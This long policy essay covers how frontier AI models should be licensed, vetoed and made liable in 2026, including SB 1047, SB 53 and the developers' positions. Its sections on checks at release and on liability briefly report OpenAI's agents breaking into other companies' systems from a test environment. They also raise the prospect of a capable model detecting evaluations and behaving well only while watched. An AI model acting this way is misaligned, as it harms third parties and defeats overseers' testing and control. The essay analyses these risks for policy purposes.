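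### What the government was already doing

Without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration planned to sign an executive order on May 21 that would have given officials 90 days to review new models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed the signing out of concern for American competitiveness and cut the review period to 30 days.

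Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it voluntary in form but noted that it set up a government-managed review period.

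The government has shown that it can block a model without a licensing law. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Claude Fable 5, which removed them from public access. This was in effect a product recall under a law written to control what foreigners may buy. Anthropic had opened Fable to general use only three days earlier, according to its June 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

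OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, after telling the government who its partners were. Altman said OpenAI was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the delay lasted 12 days. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained.

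In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The administration was deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early, and when the public could have them. He thinks OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball had reached a similar view in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote shortly before joining OpenAI. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, and predicted that the government would therefore refuse every request.

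The July clearance proved that prediction wrong, at least for GPT-5.6, but it did not address his complaint, because officials cleared the model without publishing a standard. Two cases are weak evidence of a permanent system. OpenAI agreed to a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Still, for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the two leading American developers behaved as if they needed the government's approval to release a model, and one of them had lost a model already on the market.

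OpenAI had called the executive order an important step forward, and Altman regretted only the delay. Amodei had thanked the administration and asked it to do more two days before it acted against his company. Even after losing two models, he asked in November for a stronger government veto than he had in June, this time warning against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Asking for such a power after the government has used something like it on the company's own products is better evidence of sincerity than asking without that experience. Google supported the order's early access for officials and said that its private regulator should work alongside it.

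Hassabis's plan drew wide support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Altman called it thoughtful, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it excellent, and even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything resembling licensing, preferred it to direct federal regulation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The September accord between Trump and six companies was more modest because it gives officials no power over a release.

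### Who would the regulator serve?

Critics worry first about regulatory capture, when a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The usual reply is to exempt developers or models below a threshold. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, and Anthropic would exempt even a frontier model if its developer had low enough revenue and spending. That protects small competitors, but a small company could then release a dangerous model without a test.

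Thresholds don't stop a regulator from becoming too friendly with the companies it covers. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money, and Google would put industry representatives on the board alongside independent directors. Their practical reason is that a private body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and Ball makes the same argument for private auditors with government licenses. But the developers would supply most of the money, many of the experts and, at the start, much of the advice on which tests to use. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could endanger the public.

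The objection with the most evidence is that a government could use this power for political favoritism. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over a decision to label the company a supply-chain risk when the Commerce Department restricted the company's best models. Conner accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate, but says the administration doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt because of its record and its secrecy. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or delaying a model to help a company in which the president's family has invested.

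This is a good argument for a law that sets rules for a government veto. The administration restricted Fable without any licensing statute, so refusing to pass one would not have protected Anthropic. Conner himself wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Anthropic's proposals for equal treatment and quick appeals serve the same purpose.

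Court review is an uncertain safeguard. In the supply-chain dispute, a federal court in California found in August that one of the government's labels was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel label under a different law, according to a November account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. By the time the courts agreed, a developer that depends on selling its newest model could have lost most of the benefit of winning such a case.

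### Can the government do the job, and at what cost?

In June, CAISI was poorly suited to the role OpenAI wanted to give it. Ball reports that senior officials fired its new director within days of hiring him, and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not talk to other agencies. Ball knew of nobody in the administration who had worked at a frontier developer, and he doubted that any safety standard written in June would still be relevant by September.

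OpenAI would add duties slowly, as CAISI gains people and money. Anthropic would rely on outside evaluators until a government agency can do the work. Both are sensible ways to build an institution, but they leave several years in which checks are at their weakest while models improve quickly. Amodei wrote in June that policy was already at least a year behind the technology. Whether an agency's weakness is a reason for or against a veto depends on what happens when it can't finish a test in time. If a model must pass before release, the developer would have to wait, whereas under OpenAI's deadline the model could be released untested.

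Ball says developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay loses them revenue. He also fears for the wider economy, because companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell frontier models worldwide.

A developer would lose less if all its rivals faced the same wait. A model's profitable period ends when a rival releases something better, so if the rival also has to wait 30 days, the period starts later but lasts as long. The developer would lose only the income from a single month's delay, plus the interest on its debt. It would lose more if some rivals were exempt, as Chinese developers would be in markets outside the United States. The summer's restrictions were the worst case in this respect because they applied to one company at a time.

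Ball's other arguments are about safety. Anthropic released Fable with very tight restrictions, and he thinks experience with large numbers of users would have let the company loosen them without making the model dangerous. He also thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few powerful groups, including the government, can use the best models. Pessimists can accept the danger of concentrated power and still reject the first argument. Learning from use works for faults that a company can correct afterwards, and MIRI's case for a halt is that the worst faults will not be correctable.

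### Why a check at release may come too late

Most of the powers in these proposals apply when a developer is about to release a model to the public. By then the developer has trained the model, stored its weights, tested it and probably started using it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies from inside a test environment, so no inspection at release could have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic also warns in its framework that a model safe enough to deploy "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied".

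Automated research makes the problem worse. Ball expects developers to devote a substantial share of their computing power to using their best models internally to build better ones, and says all the labs have stated that they plan to do this. A developer that did so could build several generations of models without asking to release any of them. A strict rule about releases might encourage this, because a model could speed up the company's research as soon as it was used internally but would need approval before it earned anything from customers.

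Safe Superintelligence's founders announced in 2024 that they planned only one product, a safe superintelligence. If the company kept to that plan, a regulator with power only over releases would have nothing to review until the company had already built what pessimists fear. Under Anthropic's June thresholds, a company without revenue would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

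Pessimists also doubt the tests. A model capable enough to take control might recognize an evaluation and behave well until it was over. Hassabis would have testers look for deception and read the model's written reasoning. That would catch a careless deceiver, but nobody has shown that it would catch a skilled one, so passing would prove little about the most capable models.

Amodei's November principle addresses several of these objections because it covers internal use and training. Ball reaches a similar conclusion, but he would regulate the developer as a whole instead of each model, partly because developers produce many models and may soon update them daily or hourly, leaving no clear moment to inspect them. Auditors would check how the company governs its automated research, and a company that lost its certificate would struggle to find insurance and large customers. This would put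 continuous pressure on developers, but the government could not directly stop a training run unless it made certificates compulsory.

A veto over training would also need to be fast. A frontier run may take about three months, and the safeguards that protect a developer from political favoritism, such as hearings, published reasons and appeals, take time. The June framework allowed for temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent, but officials could seldom prove that a half-trained model posed such a threat. If the process took longer than the run, the government would be ruling on a finished model that the developer might already be using. Requiring approval before training starts would avoid this problem, but none of the plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2026 includes such a rule.

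## Who should pay when a model causes serious harm?

None of those plans requires a developer to get permission before training, so some harm may occur before officials can act. Tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury, then determines who pays. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. The prospect of paying for a disaster also gives a developer a reason to avoid one.

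### Five rules and one $10 billion disaster

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and there is a 6% chance that criminals will use it to attack the power grid and cause $10 billion of damage. A $20 million filter would lower the chance to 5%, and no other affordable precaution would help. The developer installs the filter and releases the model, and the attack happens anyway.

Fathom, an AI policy group, explains that negligence law penalizes only unreasonable risks. Skipping the filter would have been unreasonable, since it cost $20 million and prevented an expected loss of $100 million (1% × $10 billion). The developer installed the filter, so it owes nothing. The criminals are liable for the full loss but can rarely pay, so it falls on the victims, their insurers and perhaps taxpayers.

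Under strict liability, the developer owes the full $10 billion no matter how careful it was. If it has only $3 billion in assets and insurance, the victims lose the other $7 billion. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would reduce that risk when several frontier developers worked on an AI model, because victims could collect the whole sum from any developer able to pay. That developer could then seek a share from the others. Businesses that only use the AI model would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

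Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. Many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. That test is close to asking whether the maker was careful, so the developer with the filter would probably win. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the developer might lose there.

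Punitive damages are a sum added to compensation to punish and deter. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would owe none. A safe harbor protects a company that has followed specified rules. Under negligence, a careful developer wouldn't be liable anyway, so it gains nothing from a safe harbor. But a safe harbor can protect a careless developer that skipped a filter the rules didn't require.

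| Rule | Careful developer that can pay | Careful developer with $3 billion | Careless developer that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $0 | $10 billion |
| Strict liability | $10 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Product liability | $10 billion if the model is defective, otherwise $0 | $3 billion or $0 | Probably $10 billion |
| Punitive damages | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Usually nothing extra |
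| Negligence with a safe harbor | $0 | $0 | $0 if it followed the listed rules |

The table assumes that nobody else was at fault and that the law treats AI like other activities, which is still uncertain. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes an implicit "liability wall" around software. Most tort claims concern physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to say what counts as careful programming. This protection may be weakening. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer.

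### The case for strict liability

After the developer installs the filter, the remaining 5% risk amounts to an expected loss of $500 million. If releasing the model would earn $300 million, a developer subject only to negligence does better by releasing it, because the public bears the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $200 million, so it would keep the model back or look for a safer design. Negligence already gives developers a reason to release models carefully, and strict liability adds a reason to consider whether to release them at all.

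*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. In a later post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil adds that it spares governments from having to settle in advance how dangerous AI is. For example, a developer convinced that the chance of disaster is 0.1% has an expected liability of only $10 million and will release the model. If it has misjudged the risk, it pays for the mistake. An official deciding whether to block the same model would have to estimate the risk, probably with less expertise than the developer.

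The summer's break-ins gave this argument new support by raising the possibility that agents will do damage even when their makers are careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, says that if reasonable care cannot remove the risk, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also thought that existing state tort law could reach some of these cases. Criminal law was less suitable because hacking offenses can require proof of intent, a standard written for people.

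Dean Ball objects to tort liability in general, because it has no natural limit when a product is as general as intelligence. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed*, he imagines someone selling water from a spring that makes people intelligent. He thinks it would be absurd to hold the seller liable for everything people do with their intelligence. He grants that a settled standard of reasonable care might one day protect firms in all but egregious cases, but he doubts that tort law works so neatly. For example, a startup may build a sales agent on a frontier model and sell it to another company, which puts several parties between the developer and any harm. His objection is stronger against strict liability, because developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly meets this objection because it covers only catastrophic harm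 and, for models with freely downloadable weights, only if the harm is foreseeable and occurs within five years of release. But within those limits the developer pays even if someone else's choices made the disaster possible.

Strict liability can also stop releases that are worth their risk. If users of the model in the example gained $400 million more than they paid for it, the total benefit would be $700 million, more than the $500 million expected loss. The developer would still hold the model back, because it would earn only $300 million. Pessimists would reply that the calculation leaves out extinction, for which no court could award damages.

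AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because social norms around AI are still forming and nobody fully understands the technology. This is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, because only negligence requires a judge to know what a careful developer would have done.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes improving negligence law instead of replacing it. He wants courts to compensate some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. He would also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. When a toaster explodes, a jury may infer a defect without learning which part failed. Similarly, when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, a jury might infer carelessness without seeing the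 training records. This would help victims who have no access to a developer's internal records. But a developer that had been careful would owe nothing, so the public would still bear the remaining 5% risk in the example.

### Anthropic's position: payment for fault

In his November essay, Amodei places Anthropic between shielding AI companies from liability and holding them strictly liable. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei writes that AI regulation should not replace or weaken existing tort liability. He argues that companies should pay for harms "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", that courts should apportion responsibility according to fault, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from a suit.

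Amodei's principle is incompatible with both a safe harbor and strict liability, as the worked example shows. A careless developer that had filed every required report would owe $10 billion under his principle and nothing under a safe harbor. A careful developer would owe nothing under his principle and $10 billion under strict liability. His only argument in that passage against making careful developers pay is consistency with current law.

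He believes the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", which makes the omission more noticeable. If he is right, strict liability would cost a careful company little on average. He could still fear that juries would blame a developer for what customers did, or that one unlucky event would bankrupt a company that had done everything right. But under his rule the public would bear that bad luck, without having chosen the risk or earned anything from it.

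Dividing damages by fault can also leave victims undercompensated when the developer was careless. Suppose a jury gave the developer 40% of the blame, the criminals 50%, and a utility that ignored a known weakness 10%. In a state that limits each defendant to its own share, the developer would owe $4 billion, and the victims would probably never collect the criminals' $5 billion.

Strict liability could still apply under the existing law that Amodei wants to keep. A court could decide that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous, as blasting is, and hold developers strictly liable. Amodei also opposes broad federal preemption and wants states free to go further in most areas. That would leave a state free to pass the Future of Life Institute's bill, even though the bill contradicts his view of when developers should pay.

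Anthropic took the same position in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, which tied liability to a failure to follow good practice. Its June 2026 framework says that complying with federal rules should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law, and that Congress should leave common-law claims alone.

### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even when a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The protection would apply only if the company had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).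 State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on February 4, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, and it was still in committee in April.

A developer that skipped the $20 million filter would probably be careless but not reckless. If its reports were public, the bill would protect it from paying for the $10 billion attack but not for a $900 million accident. Its liability would therefore fall to zero once the damage passed $1 billion, which weakens the incentive to prevent the harms that worry pessimists. The Future of Life Institute would instead impose strict liability at almost the same thresholds.

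Anthropic opposed the bill publicly. Fortune (2026) quotes its representative Cesar Fernandez as saying that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A liability shield would have saved Anthropic money after a disaster too, so the company opposed something that would have benefited it. The sacrifice was probably modest, since a company confident in its own precautions expects to need a shield less than its rivals do.

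The best argument for a liability shield is that a company can hardly plan for unlimited claims, and that protection gives it a reason to publish what it knows. But a law can require safety reports, as California's SB 53 already does, without taking away victims' claims in exchange.

By June OpenAI had changed its language. According to Zvi's summary, its blueprint asks for liability with no "blanket" safe harbors in return for federal preemption of state frontier-safety laws. OpenAI could still describe the Illinois shield as conditional and therefore not a blanket one. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint states its liability rule as a single principle and never defines the "severe risk" to which the rule applies. Since most tort law is state law, a broad clause overriding state rules on frontier safety might also remove some victims' claims. Anthropic's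 framework expressly prevents this.

Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence are harder to place. Google's June paper and Hassabis's July essay are about testing and audits, and supporting audits doesn't imply a position on who should pay when an audit misses something.

### The bills in Congress

Liability shields also have federal supporters. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for developers of AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. NBC News reported that her bill would give no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for the advice, so an injured client could still sue that person, whereas victims of a grid attack under the Illinois bill might be able to sue only the attackers.

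Other proposals would expand liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI. Private parties, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue over defective designs and missing warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Developers could also face strict liability claims, and a business that deployed the model could seek dismissal only if the developer was available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). These businesses would then have a reason to avoid developers that could not pay for a disaster. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, but it would preempt state AI rules, as Barnes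 & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains.

The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years but preserve common-law remedies, including product liability, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A state law modeled on the Future of Life Institute's bill might be preempted, because it regulates development and training by statute.

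After the summer's hacking incidents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call describes Hawley's standard as reckless design for developers and reckless deployment for users. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if it added to state tort law rather than replacing it. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing. In a statement afterward, OpenAI supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not mention liability.

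A week later Trahan published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a federal duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is the starting point of a negligence claim, so this plan is closer to Amodei's principle than to Ohm's, except that it would override state AI laws.

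### Can liability prevent a disaster no company could pay for?

Some opponents of regulation say that liability makes it unnecessary. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, calls liability "much more effective than regulation". His example is BMW and Mercedes, which paused cars that let drivers look away from the road. Both cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared paying for crashes. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, notes that the investor Joe Lonsdale made a similar case in an interview that David Sacks promoted. Marcus also wants AI companies to be liable, but he says this is no argument against regulating them.

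Kessler may be right about carmakers, but crashes are frequent and any large carmaker can pay for one. A catastrophe could cost more than an AI developer is worth. The developer in the example has only $3 billion to lose, so under strict liability it would expect to pay 5% × $3 billion = $150 million. That is less than its $300 million profit, so it would release the model. Companies can pay a smaller share of larger harms. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only 1% of the cost of a $100 trillion disaster (a little less than the world economy produces in a year).

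In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to get around this limit, but the awards would have to be enormous. If there were 1,000 incidents like the grid attack for every $100 trillion disaster, developers would bear the full risk only if each incident cost them an extra $100 billion ($100 trillion ÷ 1,000). If there were only 10, each would have to cost an extra $10 trillion, ten times what the trillion-dollar company could pay. Courts would also have to abandon their usual limits on punitive damages. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his article, lists those limits and the need to prove negligence as the two main faults of current law.

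OpenAI's July break-ins show why ordinary damages are too small. The break-ins were among the clearest warnings so far but did little economic damage, so even strict liability would have cost the company little. The Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not have applied to them.

Large penalties for small incidents could also, as Weil acknowledges, lead companies to eliminate these warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train small, visible hacks out of its agents without fixing whatever would make a more capable model seize control. Weil would therefore raise the penalty most for incidents whose prevention would also make the larger disaster less likely. A court would then need to know how closely the two risks are linked, which alignment researchers disagree about.

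Insurance could supply some of the missing money. In a February 2026 talk, Weil proposed coverage requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer that no insurer would cover could not go ahead, so the requirement would work somewhat like a license. Nuclear power has a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and caps their liability in return. Neither the duties in Anthropic's June framework nor the elements OpenAI listed for a federal law include compulsory insurance. Insurers also owe nothing beyond the policy limit, so they have no financial reason to care whether a disaster just exhausts the policy or kills everyone.

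Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but insufficient on its own, because incentives are misaligned. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung similarly give tort law a supporting role beside regulation in Lawfare. Penalties that apply before any harm avoid the problem of companies being unable to pay for the damage they cause, because a regulator can set the penalties at a level the company can pay. Anthropic's framework includes such penalties for developers that fail to test their models or report incidents, with fines that would rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue. In 2024, however, the company asked California to narrow enforcement before harm in SB 1047.

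## What did the developers do when bills were on the table?

SB 1047 is a good test of how the developers treat a binding rule because it nearly became law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May. Both chambers passed a heavily amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

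### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Governor Newsom covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full text to the state attorney general on request.

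The central rule barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. From 2026 an outside auditor would check developers' compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

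If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

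Even this bill contained none of the four measures that pessimists want. It set a compute threshold but no cap, and it required developers to be able to stop but did not order them to. Developers judged the risk themselves, without needing official approval for a model, and the state could go to court if it disagreed. Liability followed the negligence standard of reasonable care. The ban did cover a company's own use of a model, including use in building the next one, which several of the developers' 2026 proposals left out.

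### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in a letter on July 23, 2024, that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all the changes it listed. It agreed that private companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks and that the public deserved honest information about companies' safety plans.

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties because its plan fell below the required standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good plan contained. Its leaders had spent months writing its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under that policy had still uncovered many ambiguities. It also argued that officials who had never built a frontier model could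 easily require the wrong things and lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a plan, but the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a catastrophe was imminent or if a company lied about its plan or failed to write, publish or follow it. If a plan below best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that a laptop's maker has no realistic way to prevent an attack by a terrorist who uses the laptop, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

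Like liability in general, this kind of deterrence is weak against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes would help only if officials recognized one in time, and Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency most likely to have the expertise to do so.

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that passed.

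| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Mostly adopted; courts could still issue orders before harm |
| Abolish the new Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency received some of its powers |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing power | Adopted |
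| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Rejected; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the plan | Rejected; protection stayed broader |

Lawmakers restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalize a company that published no plan. Under the final text, the main fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat, so the state's remedy for a missing plan was a court order.

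Amodei signed a second letter on August 21, this time to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but it now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies publish a plan and describe it honestly, since some companies had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that audits might drift from the core safety questions.

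That was weak support for a bill that Anthropic had helped to rewrite. But Anthropic's forecast that prescriptive rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established, has held up well. Amodei asked for an aviation-style regulator 22 months later, slightly sooner than forecast. The powers Anthropic then proposed to Congress included letting an agency go to court to keep a model off the market, which is close to the power that had worried it in California.

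### OpenAI, Google and the veto

On the day of Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that rules for frontier models affect national security and competitiveness, so the federal government should set them. He also argued that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that differing state laws might drive engineers and companies out of California. Kwon supported the goal of developing frontier systems safely.

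Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans but did not argue that the plans, tests or audits were bad ideas. Kwon's case for federal rules would have been stronger if OpenAI had been backing a federal bill of similar force. The three bills he listed would have supported the US AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education, but as he described them, none placed a duty on developers.

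Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Meta and Microsoft also sent critical letters. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, which was a plainer endorsement than Anthropic's. His company, xAI, does not present itself as especially cautious.

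Employees also disagreed with their companies. More than 100 current and former staff of the leading labs signed a letter in September asking Newsom to approve the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier that year, told The Markup that he did not think the company should be trusted to follow its own procedures when money and power were at stake. He welcomed the bill's whistleblower protections, which the large companies hardly mentioned in their letters.

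Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons that differed from both companies'. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized ones became just as dangerous. Anthropic had welcomed that narrow focus. Newsom also disagreed with OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop.

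The message therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's letter caused the veto. Opposition from Google, Meta, investors and members of Congress may have mattered more than any argument, but a governor has little reason to put that in writing. Anthropic's hesitation may also have hurt the bill, because a firm endorsement from a frontier developer would have made it harder to say that the bill threatened the industry.

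### Do rules written early miss the real risks?

Amodei returned to SB 1047 in a footnote to his June 2026 essay and wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about it because of a problem Anthropic had met in its own voluntary policy. When the company set itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A legislature can seldom revise a law as quickly as a company can revise its own policy.

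This is a sensible reason to object to detailed technical mandates, but it fits the final version of the bill less well than the July 2024 version, under which a new state agency would have written guidance that developers had to consider. In August 2024 Anthropic itself described the required safety plans as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies. A developer that discovered a new risk could have rewritten its plan and sent the attorney general the new text within 30 days.

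SB 1047 also covered the right kinds of danger, since its definition of critical harm included both cyberattacks and autonomous misconduct. Amodei changed his mind about regulation in 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and in that summer's break-ins, agents attacked targets nobody had chosen. The break-ins did less damage than the bill's $500 million threshold, but developers would also have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report its July incident within 72 hours.

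Amodei could reply that listing the dangers is the easy part, and that a state could still have required useless tests for each one. Nobody can check this, because the law never took effect. Either way, his argument supports laws that let an agency revise the tests as it learns, but it doesn't justify making the state wait for harm before fining a company that ignored its own plan.

### The transparency laws

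After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert group, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, drawing partly on its report. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached consensus. It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks after the endorsement.

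Lawmakers had softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and amended the bill so that risk assessments of models used only inside a company would go to the state as confidential summaries instead of being made public. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in less than eight minutes, so the penalty works mainly by embarrassing the company.

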